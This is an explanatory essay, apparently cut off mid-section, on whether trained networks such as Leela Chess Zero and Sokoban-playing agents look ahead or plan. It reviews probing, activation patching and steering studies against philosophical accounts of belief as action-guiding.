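# Lookahead and planning inside trained neural networks, and whether they show action guided by belief

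## What would it mean for a network to act on a belief?

A neural network is a program controlled by millions or billions of numbers, which training adjusts until the outputs suit some task. Researchers have found states inside several trained networks that encode something still to come, such as later moves in a chess game, a route through a box-pushing puzzle, or a rhyme word the network has not yet written. In several cases, changing such a state also changed the network's behaviour. Many philosophers hold that a belief is, at least in part, a state that guides action, so these findings bear on whether such networks believe anything.

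*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) includes a chess puzzle in which White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn can capture it. The capture is Black's only reply, and White then moves a rook to h4 and gives checkmate. No other first move wins. The network inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, finds the knight move. A human player who found it would probably say she gave up the knight because she believed the rook would mate on h4. What would have to be true inside the network for the same explanation to apply to it?

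Playing the right move does not show that a network acted on a belief. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, imagines a driver, Maha, whose partner phones and asks her to fetch the children from school by a route she has never driven. She comes home with the children. She may have used a map, tried every street until she found the school, or followed a habit of turning right that happens to lead there in her town. Her arrival is consistent with all of these explanations, and the knight move could likewise have been produced in different ways. To find out why the network played it, we have to look inside the network, and we have to know beforehand what a belief would look like there.

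### Belief as a map for steering

In a 1929 manuscript, *General Propositions and Causality*, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey called a simple belief "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019), Ramsey was following the American pragmatist C. S. Peirce here, and distinguished beliefs by their causes and effects. On this view, a chicken that refuses to eat one kind of caterpillar after bad experiences with it believes that such caterpillars are poisonous, and it doesn't need words to believe this. Ramsey thought people's beliefs typically also involve words and an attitude of assent towards them, which makes a chess network closer to the chicken than to a person.

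Robert Stalnaker made the idea more exact in *Inquiry* (1984), in passages that Stanley quotes at length in *"Assertion" and Intentionality*. On his account, a person who believes that p is inclined to behave in ways that would generally satisfy her desires, whatever they are, if p and her other beliefs were true. A person who desires that p is inclined to behave in ways that would generally make p true if her beliefs were true. Belief also depends on its causes, since a belief that p is a state that one is in, under optimal conditions, only if p. These causes give the state its content, and its connection with action through desire makes it a belief rather than another kind of representation.

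Drawing on Ramsey and Stalnaker, we can say that a state plays the action-guiding role when the system that has it chooses actions that make sense given the state's content and the system's aims.

An account of acting on a belief has to mention aims, because the same belief can lead to opposite actions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of Jay, who wants to avoid Sally and hears that she will be at tonight's party. We would expect him to stay away. If he were longing to see her, the same belief would lead him to go. In chess, a grandmaster who wants to win plays the knight to g6 because she believes that the rook would then mate, and the same belief leads a grandmaster who is trying to let a child win to leave the knight where it is.

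Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, put this dependence into a formula. Their agent walks through a maze to reach a gem, and may first need keys from closed boxes. The probability that it takes action *a*, given belief *b* and goal *g*, is

P(*a* | *b*, *g*) ∝ exp(−β · Q_*g*(*b*, *a*)),

where Q is the estimated cost of the best plan that begins with *a* and reaches *g* from the state the agent believes it is in, and β sets how strictly the agent prefers cheap plans. Belief and goal both enter through Q, so neither fixes the action alone. The researchers then showed animations of such an agent to 100 people and asked them what it believed about the boxes. If it needed a blue key and walked straight past box 1, people concluded that it did not believe the box held one. The model's judgements correlated with theirs at 0.92.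 A rival model, which assumed that the agent always steps physically closer to its gem and never makes a detour for a key, managed 0.04. The study concerns how people attribute beliefs, so it cannot settle what goes on in a network, but it does suggest that people can hardly attribute beliefs at all without assuming an aim and some planning.

It seems fair to treat the chess network as aiming to win, because it was trained to match the results of an earlier version of the program, which searched through continuations for good moves. A language model's aim is harder to identify. A model that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive would both do better with more true beliefs, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, but they would write quite different things.

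### From input to action

Leela's network and today's language models are both transformers. A transformer splits its input into pieces, gives each piece a list of numbers, and rewrites these lists in a fixed series of steps called layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions, in amounts the network computes anew for each input, and then a small ordinary network processes each position separately. The numbers at a given layer and position are called activations, and most experiments on lookahead involve reading or changing them.

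In Leela's network, the pieces of the input are the 64 squares of the board, and attention can carry information from any square to any other. After 15 layers, the network scores each possible move using only the final lists for the move's starting and ending squares, then turns the scores into probabilities. This makes it a policy network, meaning one that takes in a situation and gives a probability to each possible action. The full Leela program combines this network with a separate procedure that explores continuations move by move. Jenner and colleagues switched that procedure off, so any lookahead they found had to happen within a single pass through the layers.

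A language model processes text as words or parts of words, and attention runs only from earlier words to later ones. Given "New Orleans is in", a good model assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a very low one to "banana". This prediction comes from the last position in the last layer. A program then picks a likely word, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model thus acts one word at a time, and the procedure does not require it to choose any later word in advance.

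### Heuristic, lookahead, search, planning

A network could reach the knight move in several ways, and they matter differently for belief.

The network might use a heuristic, a rule that picks an action from features of the present situation without representing any later step. Jenner and colleagues give the example of the knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once. Forks are often good, and a network could learn to favour them from their geometry alone. For the puzzle, the rule might be to move a knight near the enemy king whenever a rook has a clear path to the edge of the board. Such a rule doesn't represent a rook on h4. Memorising answers would be even simpler, but it fails on new cases. Yetman compares it to a table of products up to 12 × 12, which contains no answer for 13 × 12, and chess players constantly meet positions that nobody has seen before.

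In lookahead, the network chooses its present action using internal states that represent later actions or their results. In the chess example, this means that a state representing the rook's later move to h4 helps produce the knight's move to g6. Search is lookahead that compares several possible lines, such as the knight sacrifice and an immediate rook move. Jenner and colleagues tested for lookahead along a single line and left open whether the network compares lines.

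Planning requires the network to form a sequence of future actions, evaluate it by its expected results, and act on it. Ying's agent plans when it goes to a box because the box holds the key to a door with the gem behind it. A chess player plans without searching if they think of only one line, work out that it ends in mate, and play it. A network could also look ahead without planning. It might form a state for "rook to h4" only because rooks tend to land there in similar positions, and that state might favour the knight move even though no part of the network had computed that the line ends in mate.

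The difference affects which belief one could attribute to the network. "The rook will go to h4" and "mate follows" are different beliefs, and a human player's explanation of the move would depend on the second. If the network uses only a heuristic, that explanation is false of it, though it may have other beliefs about the pieces.

### Reading a state and changing it

To find out whether a state about the future exists at all, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that receives only the network's activations and has to predict some chosen fact from them. For the puzzle, one would collect many positions with known best lines, label each with the square of White's second move, and see whether the probe can name that square in positions it has not met. Success indicates that the activations carry information about the move, in the sense in which smoke carries information about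 fire, to borrow an illustration from Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* Yetman defines this as mutual information, which for a state R and a feature *z* one can write as

I(R, *z*) = H(*z*) − H(*z* | R).

H(*z*) is the uncertainty about the feature, and H(*z* | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the state is known. If half the positions in a collection end in mate, H(*z*) is one bit. A state that occurs in only one kind of position removes all of that uncertainty and so carries one bit of information about the feature, while a state that occurs equally often in both kinds carries none.

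In chess this definition is easy to satisfy. The starting position determines whether mate follows, so even a copy of the board contains all the information about the mate. If a simple probe can detect the mate, that is evidence that the information is in a form later layers could use without much further computation. A complicated probe doesn't provide this evidence, because it may have computed the answer itself. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that complex probes risk finding features the network does not use.

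Simple probes can also mislead. Herrmann and Levinstein recount their earlier tests of probes that seemed to detect whether a language model took a statement to be true. The probes were right over 80 per cent of the time on common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when the researchers added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had apparently picked up something that only correlated with truth in the original sentences. A probe's failure to find information is also weak evidence that the information is missing, because another probe might have found it.

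Activation patching goes further by changing the network's state while it runs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and replaces one activation with its saved value. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation helped to carry information about which landmark was named. For the chess puzzle, one would alter a single piece so that the sacrifice no longer works, run the network on the altered board, and paste its activations at h4 into a run on the original board. A sharp fall in the probability of the knight move would mean that the network's choice of that move depended on the information stored at h4.

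Copying an activation from the altered input into the original tests whether that activation is necessary for the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. These tests can give different results, because restoring activation A alone does nothing if the output also needs activation B, and damaging A alone does nothing if B is enough to produce the output. Patching also cannot locate the parts of the network that handle whatever the two inputs share. For example, comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" can locate the parts that handle the person, but not the parts that make the answer a country. The result holds only for the kinds of input the experimenter compared.

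Ablation is a blunter method, in which the experimenter removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value, and observes what breaks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, treats these replacements as ways of corrupting activations and places them in the same family of methods as patching. But zero is an arbitrary value for a network. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for such experiments, notes that zeroing inherently produces activations outside the network's normal range, so a drop in performance may reflect general damage. Ablation can also make an important component look less important than it is, because backup components can take over when another one fails. Heimersheim and Nanda describe such backups, which in one study made up about 70 per cent of the lost contribution.

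The remaining method is steering, which adds a chosen vector to an activation to push the network towards some concept or output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a language model that has to say whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. It picks the umbrella. The experimenter then pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" in the direction that represents falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, as at least some protection, it does what a person would do who wanted to stay dry but had stopped trusting umbrellas. That would be a good result, but a vector that simply made the word "newspaper" more likely would produce the same answer without changing the model's representation of umbrellas. Successful steering also does not prove that the network ever enters such a state unaided.

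### Available, used, guiding

These methods give three grades of evidence. Information is *available* if researchers can read it out of the network, *used* if changing it changes the output, and *guiding* if the output changes in a way that fits the new information.

Yetman distinguishes use from guidance with the example of a map of Toronto, which can help someone cross the city but can also soak up spilled milk. Without the map, the table would stay wet, but redrawing every street on it would not change how the milk spreads, because the map's content plays no part in soaking it up. Yetman therefore looks for interventions that alter a state and change behaviour in ways appropriate to what the state represents, and quotes the philosopher Rosa Cao's demand for changes "in intelligible ways relating to the putative content".

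If an experimenter overwrites the activations at h4 and the network just becomes less likely to play the knight move, this shows only that the network used the state. To show that the state guides action, the experimenter should change what it represents, for example to a bishop mating on another square after a different first move, and then find that the network plays that first move. Naming the expected move before the test helps a great deal, since almost any change seems to make sense afterwards.

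However, a representation can guide an action that fails. Someone who follows the Toronto map with a reversed compass will reliably get lost because of what the map shows. This is one more reason to establish what a system is aiming at, and how the rest of it works, before judging which action a representation's content calls for.

### The argument and what could support it

With these grades in place, the case for belief in a network comes down to four premises:

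1. The network has a state that carries information about a situation.
2. That state changes what the network does.
3. It does so in line with its content.
4. A state that does this is a belief, or near enough.

If all four hold, the network has at least one belief, or something near enough.

Probes can provide evidence that the network has an informative state. The best evidence comes from simple probes that still work when the fact of interest is separated from the features that usually accompany it, as truth is from affirmative wording in the negated sentences. Patching and ablation test whether the state changes behaviour, preferably with a control that disturbs another part of the network by a similar amount. Both kinds of test can succeed without settling the claim about the state's content. For instance, a large fall in the odds of the knight move would be expected whether the h4 state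 carried the information that mate was coming to later layers or was part of some heuristic that no one has yet described.

To support the claim that a state affects action in line with its content, an experimenter has to change that content, by patching or steering, and get the specific action that suits the new content. This evidence is the hardest to obtain. The experimenter has to interpret correctly what the state represents and make an assumption about the network's aim. An intervention that pushes the output directly can also produce the same action even if the claim is false.

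Experiments of this kind cannot establish that a state which guides a network's actions is a belief, because that step needs a philosophical argument. Stalnaker's formula gives some support, but it requires a disposition to serve one's desires *whatever they are*, and there are few chances to see the states of a network that only ever plays to win serve any other aim. Herrmann and Levinstein count use as only one requirement for belief, alongside accuracy, coherence and uniformity across subjects. Yetman, whose conditions for representation come close to the first three premises, stays neutral on whether such representations are beliefs and deals only with states that are supposed to match the world. A state about the rook on h4 might not be supposed to match the world. A player who has already decided to put the rook there also has a state about that move which shapes the moves before it,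 and we would ordinarily call that state an intention.

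## Does a chess network look ahead before it moves?

A human player who sacrifices a knight has usually seen the mate that follows. Leela's policy network also finds such sacrifices, and it plays well without any outside search. A program that used only this kind of network, with one pass per position, reached a rating above 2600 on Lichess, far above most amateurs. As Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, the network learns to reproduce the share of visits that a separate search gave to each move. It therefore has to produce in one pass an answer that the search reached by examining many positions. It could do this by working through some continuations itself or by learning which features of a position tend to go with which answers, and its training doesn't determine which.

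### A list of numbers for every square

Leela's network has 109 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about as many as GPT-2 small, an early language model. It keeps a list of 768 numbers for each square, and each of its 15 layers has 24 attention heads. Each head computes a 64-by-64 table of weights that set how much information each square receives from every other square.

This layout suggests where to look for information about later moves. The network scores each move from the final lists for the squares where the move starts and ends, so Jenner and colleagues guessed that earlier layers store later moves in a similar way, and that information about the rook's move would be at h4. The guess could still be wrong, because attention can copy information about any square to any other. Many other chess networks don't offer this starting point. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender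 and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this design with networks that read a game as a sequence of moves and with networks whose input pieces don't correspond to squares.

Leela normally receives earlier positions from the game as well as the current one. That would have made patching awkward, because altering the board would also have meant inventing a history for it. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained the network a little further, until it played equally well from the current position alone.

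### Finding positions that call for calculation

People play many chess moves without calculating, so the researchers wanted positions where a quick impression would probably mislead. They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a recorded principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. They count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's move to h4 in the knight sacrifice is the third move.

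The researchers used a much weaker chess network, Little Demon 2, with 390,000 parameters, to help select the puzzles. They discarded a puzzle as too easy if this network gave more than 10 per cent probability to any of the moves the player had to find. They also required Leela to give each of those moves at least 50 per cent, because if Leela had failed a puzzle, they would not have known which of the many wrong lines to look for inside it. To make the line predictable, they required the weak network to give the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 per cent, remained.

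The weak network also helped to choose the altered boards for patching. For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred boards by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving another piece to a different square. It kept boards on which Leela's probability for the original best move dropped below 10 per cent while the weak network's preference for that move barely fell. It rejected boards that were much better for the player, because the original move might score badly there only because an excellent new move was available. From the remaining boards, it chose the one that changed the weak network's preferences least. A shallow rule should treat the original and altered boards almost alike, whereas lookahead should distinguish them. The researchers set these thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not tune them on the experimental results.

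### The square where the rook will land

Jenner and colleagues patched activations from each altered board into a run on the original, one square and one layer at a time. They measured the damage in log odds. If *p* is the probability of the correct move, its log odds are

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

In layer 10, patching the third move's target square (the square where the piece lands) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. A drop of that size multiplies the odds by e^(−1.88), or about 0.15. A move that began with a probability of 50 per cent would fall to about 13 per cent, and one that began at 90 per cent would fall to about 58 per cent.

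They also measured the damage from the most damaging other square in each puzzle, chosen from the 61 that remained after leaving out the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves. It averaged 0.55, which would lower a probability of 50 per cent only to about 37 per cent. Picking the most damaging square after the fact favours the other squares, but the third move's target still did more than three times as much damage.

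The square where patching matters most also changes from layer to layer. In the early layers it is the altered square, since nothing else in the input differs. In the last layers it is the first move's target, because the network computes the move's score there. Any network of this design would probably show both effects. The importance of the third move's target in the middle layers is surprising. The score for the knight's move does not draw directly on the final activations at h4, so information from h4 must reach g6 or the knight's starting square before the end.

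Leela also has a value head, a small final stage that uses the same 15 layers to estimate the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. In a later version of their paper, Jenner and colleagues reported that the same patches to the third move's target also lowered the estimated chance of winning. This fits the idea that the information at h4 concerns whether the line works, but the support is modest. The two outputs share almost all of their computation, so one would expect a patch that worsens one to worsen the other.

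### Heads that connect the moves

If information at h4 affects the knight's move, some part of the network has to carry it to g6. The researchers patched the output of each attention head in turn, and one head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), had a much larger average effect than any of the other 359. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, its largest attention weight was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's, such as from h4 to g6. When the researchers set this single weight to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in more than 10 per cent of puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

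The network computes about 1.5 million attention weights for every position, so it is striking that a single one can matter this much, even if only in a minority of puzzles. In the others, the information may travel by different routes, or the network's choice of move may not depend on that information.

A player who calculates also works out what the later move would achieve. To test whether the network does this, Jenner and colleagues used attention heads whose weights match how a piece moves. In a "knight head", each square exchanges information mainly with squares a knight's jump away. They identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads by inspecting examples. They left out king heads because few of the puzzles begin with a king move, and pawn heads because pawns capture differently from how they move. The network seems to handle queens mostly by combining rook and bishop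 heads.

Suppose a rook goes from d4 to h4 on the third move. The researchers zeroed every weight by which the rook heads carry information out of h4, except the weight leading to d4. The network could still relate the rook on d4 to h4, but these heads could no longer spread information about what a rook on h4 would attack. The researchers used only puzzles whose best line continues past the third move, so that there were consequences left to work out. In 60 per cent of these puzzles, the log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the same square in the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

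In most of these puzzles, the network needed information about the rook's effects from the square it would later move to. This suggests that the consequences of the later move influence the choice of the earlier one, and that the network doesn't favour the knight's move merely because rooks often land on h4 in similar positions. Some doubt remains because rook heads probably serve many simpler purposes too. A network could use them to check which lines are open in the present position, without representing a rook that has already moved.

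### Reading the third move

The patching results show that the third move's target matters, but they don't show that the network encodes which move will come third. For this the researchers trained a probe modelled on L12H12. Write *h*_*y* for the activations at square *y*, and *t*₁ and *t*₃ for the target squares of the first and third moves. The probe's probability that the third move lands on *y* is

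P(*t*₃ = *y* | *t*₁) ∝ exp((U *h*_*y*) · (V *h*_*t*₁)),

where U and V are matrices that the probe learns, each of which compresses 768 numbers into 32. The probe thus compares every square with the first move's target and favours the square that matches it best.

The researchers trained the probe on 70 per cent of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. After layer 12, it predicted the right square 92 per cent of the time. The same kind of probe, trained on a copy of Leela with random weights, was right 15 per cent of the time. Guessing among 64 squares would be right less than 2 per cent of the time, so even an untrained network carries some useful information about the board, but most of the probe's accuracy must come from what Leela learned. Sandmann and colleagues reapplied the selection criteria, obtained 23,601 solved puzzles, and got 90 per cent. They found similar patterns in all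 three kinds of evidence, even in puzzles where the solution appears in an earlier layer but the network outputs a different move.

These figures depend on the choice of puzzles. Each puzzle has a single best line, and Leela gives high probability to the player's moves in it. In an ordinary position with several reasonable continuations, there may be no definite third move to read from the network.

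### Longer lines and rival lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these methods to longer puzzles and to positions with two promising moves. In most groups of five-move puzzles, patching the fifth move's target square lowered the odds of the correct first move. Cruz also collected 2,200 seven-move puzzles, relaxing the difficulty filter to get enough. Patching the seventh move's target square had a small effect in most groups. Cruz plots a probe's accuracy on the seventh move for one group, where the probe did only slightly better than on a random network.

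Cruz concludes that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and that the seventh move is near its limit. Both players' turns count, so the seventh move is the player's own fourth. The experiments concern the squares where pieces land, so they are not evidence that Leela represents the whole board as it would look seven moves later.

The results depended heavily on the type of position. Cruz labelled puzzles by the squares on which successive moves land, giving each new square the next number. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle because the knight and the pawn that captures it both land on g6, and the rook lands on a different square.

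| Label | What happens | Effect of patching the third move's target |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent captures on the first square and the player moves elsewhere | Strong |
| 123 | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| 122 | The opponent moves elsewhere and the player captures there | Weak |

The same order held for the fifth move when Cruz looked at the last three moves of a five-move line, and it held roughly for the seventh. When the third, fourth and fifth moves had the same arrangement as a 112 puzzle, L12H12 carried information from the fifth move's target back to the first. So the head seems to respond more to how moves relate to each other than to how far ahead they are. There were exceptions, such as lines of the form 12334, in which the head carried information from the third move although Cruz's rule predicted the fifth.

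The network also uses different heads for different positions. L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, and L12H17 matters more when it doesn't. When all three moves land on one square, patching identifies two heads in layer 11 instead. In 122 and 123 puzzles, no single head stood out.

To find out whether Leela considers more than one line of play, Cruz searched about 4 million Lichess puzzles for positions in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent, and each later move in the lines that followed at least 70 per cent. The first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares, and neither line could lead to a quick mate. Only 609 puzzles qualified. Patching the first move's target square in one line raised the odds of the other line's first move, as expected, and patching the third move's target square often did too.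 The attention head L12H12 appeared to carry information back along each line separately.

### Is this search?

Jenner and colleagues left open whether Leela compares several lines, as search requires. Jenner points out that a network could look ahead without comparing lines. It might follow one promising line and, if that turns out badly, fall back on a safe-looking move it has not examined. Cruz's two-line puzzles are evidence against Leela only ever following one line, since the later moves of both lines affect its choice.

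These results don't show, however, that any part of the network compares the lines. Leela turns its scores into probabilities that sum to one, so lowering the score of one first move raises the probability of the other, even if the network doesn't relate the two scores before that final step.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, give some reason to think that a chess network works on several candidate moves in parallel, then chooses between them by their final scores. They studied BT4, a newer Leela network, by approximating its layers with many components, called features, only a few of which are active at once. For each of the two most probable moves in a position, they listed the 100 features that most influenced that move's probability. The two lists overlapped by only 7 per cent on average, and by under 2 per cent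 where the network gave one move a much higher probability. In those clear-cut positions, removing a feature changed later features on the same move's list by 67 per cent on average, and those on the other move's list by about 2 per cent. Some of this separation follows from the network's design, because it scores each move from the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on.

That is search in a thin sense. A conventional chess program also uses what it has found so far to choose which position to examine next, and it searches deeper where the outcome is unclear. None of these studies found anything like that in Leela, which uses the same 15 layers for every position, however difficult.

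### Could heuristics explain the results?

The main rival explanation is that the network has learned a large stock of patterns in training, some of which cover several moves. A reader commenting on the post in which Jenner and colleagues presented their results applied this explanation to the knight sacrifice. The network would first learn that moving a knight to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. With more training, it would learn exceptions, such as when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or a black knight on g2 guards h4. Such a network would still need information about h4, because the combination works only if the rook can get there, so patching h4 would spoil its answer too. The reader concluded that these experiments cannot, even in principle, separate lookahead from pattern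 recognition.

Jenner replied that pattern recognition and lookahead lie on a continuum. A network could learn the pattern for exactly these squares, or for their mirror images as well, or it could learn that the pawn on h7 cannot really protect g6, which would also cover captures there by other pieces. Each version is more general than the last, and the most general would be a procedure for trying out moves. Jenner guessed that Leela sits somewhere in the middle. The critic answered that the argument holds without a sharp boundary, as long as something that is plainly pattern recognition would produce the same results. On this view, the test is how the network handles new combinations. If no training game had ever shown a bishop blocking this mate, a network that looks ahead could still find the block by going through the moves, while a network that relies on stored patterns would have none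 for it.

I think that is the right test, but nobody can run it properly without controlling the training data, and the existing evidence is mixed. The attention results favour a fairly general mechanism. A single head links later moves to earlier ones across thousands of puzzles with different pieces on different squares, and it does this for fifth moves as well as third moves. If the network had learned a separate pattern for each kind of combination, there would be no obvious reason to expect this.

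The selection of puzzles weakens the evidence for lookahead. The first and second moves share a target square in 83 per cent of the filtered puzzles, against 47 per cent of the original collection, mainly because the filter favours sacrifices that the opponent captures. In the remaining 17 per cent, nearly all the effects were weaker, and the result for head L12H12 reversed. Zeroing its other 4,095 weights did more harm than zeroing the one that links the third move to the first. The head's role may therefore be partly specific to sacrifices. Jenner also had the impression that these mechanisms are much rarer in random positions, and noted that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary ones. The filter also does not rule out every heuristic, because a puzzle that a network with 390,000 parameters fails to solve might still be solvable with patterns that a network with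 109 million has room to store.

A further difficulty is that patching the target square of the second move, the opponent's reply, has little effect, even when it differs from the first move's target. A person calculating the sacrifice would have to consider that reply, the pawn's capture on g6. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be obvious in these puzzles. They add that removing information about the opponent's best reply would not make the network rate the first move lower, so the patch might leave its choice unchanged even if it did represent the reply. Cruz's probes could read the second move's target with high accuracy, and the fourth move's less well. The network therefore contains information about the replies, but these experiments have not shown that it uses that information.

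Sandmann and colleagues sent intermediate activations straight to the output stage, skipping the later layers, to see which move the network would have chosen at each point. In one mate-in-two puzzle, it first chose queen moves and then greedy captures. By layer 9 it ranked checks highest, and it chose the correct knight sacrifice only at the end. In a tournament between versions of the network cut off at different layers, the rating rose from 993 after layer 5 to 1,117 after layer 11, and then to 2,268 by the final layer. Much of the gain comes around and after the layer where L12H12 operates. This timing is consistent with simple rules generating candidate moves and later layers factoring in their consequences, but it doesn't prove that the network works this way.

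Two studies of other chess networks also suggest that the networks rely heavily on familiar patterns. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that a 270-million-parameter network, which plays at a rating of 2750 without search, drops closer to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. A general ability to look ahead should survive the shuffle, although it would be of little use if the network could no longer judge the positions it reached. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied Maia-3, which imitates human players at a chosen skill level. Raising the skill level shifted the computation towards deeper layers, and the size of the shift depended more on the kind of tactic than on the number of moves to calculate. The shift was no larger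 for mates in three than for mates in one, but it was much larger for knight forks that attacked king and queen together.

On balance, I think Leela has learned some reusable machinery that relates a later move to an earlier one and works best for certain kinds of combination. That is lookahead in the sense used here, even if much of the computation around it is heuristic. Cruz is more cautious and says the experiments cannot settle whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

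### What nobody has explained yet

Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they have no precise account of the algorithm. They can identify the square that matters and a head that carries information from it, but they can't explain how the network selects h4 from all the squares a rook might reach, or exactly what the activations there represent. Lin and colleagues traced a fuller chain of computation in one example from the newer network, which is still far from a general description.

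This gap also leaves open whether the network chooses its move according to what the state represents. The activations that Jenner and colleagues pasted into h4 always came from a board on which the sacrifice was a bad move. They did not write a different winning line into the network to see whether it would play that line's first move.

The closest evidence in chess for action guided by belief comes from Lin and colleagues, who studied the network Leela. In one position, the queen can give mate by capturing a pawn on h7, which no black rook defends. They found a feature that marks squares defended by an enemy rook, and copied its activation from g7 to h7. The probability of the queen's capture fell from 28.75 to 9.32 per cent, although the board had not changed. A player who wrongly believed that the rook guarded h7 would also be less inclined to capture there. However, the feature describes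 the present board, so this is better evidence that Leela's choices depend on its representation of the pieces than on its representation of future moves.

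## Can researchers rewrite a network's plan and have it follow the new one?

Unlike the researchers who studied Leela, others have written new plans into networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and if the corner isn't a target, the level can't be solved. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target can also make the level unsolvable, because that box may block a corridor with another box inside.

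### An agent without a model of its world

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained an agent, a program that chooses actions in an environment, on 900,000 Sokoban levels with four boxes each. They gave it no component for predicting what a move would do and no search procedure, so it had to learn the game from rewards alone. It received 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small fraction of a point for every step.

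They called the design a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. A DRC agent is recurrent, meaning it carries its internal state from one move to the next, unlike Leela's network as Jenner and colleagues ran it. The most studied version has three layers, each keeping 32 numbers for every square of the grid. It runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each pass is called a tick. Within a layer, a square receives information mainly from its immediate neighbours.

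The agent behaved much like a planner. It solved 99 per cent of test levels, while an agent with a built-in model for simulating future moves solved 84 per cent. When the researchers raised the number of boxes from four to seven, its performance dropped by only 3.5 per cent. Most suggestively, it solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels when Guez and colleagues held it still for up to ten steps at the start, so that it processed the same board repeatedly. A simpler recurrent network gained nothing from the delay.

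Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour alone. Their results do not show how the agent finds its moves, because extra time could also help a network that applies heuristics repeatedly.

### Three conditions for planning

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DRC agent of their own, which solved 97.3 per cent of unseen levels, and looked inside it. They count an agent as planning if it meets three conditions:

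1. It forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions.
2. It evaluates these plans by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence what it does.

The researchers guessed that an agent in a grid world would plan square by square, so they defined two labels for each square. The *agent approach direction* is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. The *box push direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either label can also be "never". If the agent is going to push a box two squares right and then one square up, the box's present square is labeled "right", the next square "right", and the one after that "up". Together, the labels trace a route across the board. They describe what the agent will actually do, so the researchers could fill them in only after it had finished playing.

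### Reading the routes

To test the first condition, Bush and colleagues trained probes that received only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer and had to predict that square's label. Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could be right most of the time by giving that answer everywhere. The researchers therefore scored the probes by macro F1. For a single label,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

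where P is the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are correct, and R is the share of the label's true cases that the probe finds. Macro F1 is the average over all five labels, so each direction counts as much as "never".

For box pushes, a probe on the agent's middle layer scored about 0.93, while a probe given only the raw contents of the square scored about 0.25. For the agent's own approach, the scores were 0.86 and 0.23. The contents of one square reveal almost nothing about a route, so that baseline is easy to beat. When both kinds of probe received a three-by-three patch of squares, the baseline for box pushes rose to 0.52, but the probe on the agent's activations improved only to 0.95. So the agent seems to store each part of a route in its activations for that square. The probes are also far too small to compute a route, which suggests that the agent has already computed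 most of it.

The agent's plan is more like a map with arrows on it than a timed list of instructions, such as "left in one step, up in two steps". Researchers used the same method to look for such lists. These probes received a whole layer's activations and had 64 times as many parameters, yet they did only slightly better than their baseline.

The researchers then watched the arrows develop from tick to tick. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, often several at once, until the pieces met. In one level, the first route took a box down a short corridor to the central target. The box would have blocked the corridor and kept the agent from reaching the side it needed to push from. Over the next few ticks, that route disappeared and a longer one replaced it. In other levels, the arrows at first led two boxes to the same target, and then one of them changed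 to a free target. The network even formed routes on boards from which the researchers had removed the agent, although it sometimes lost them after many steps.

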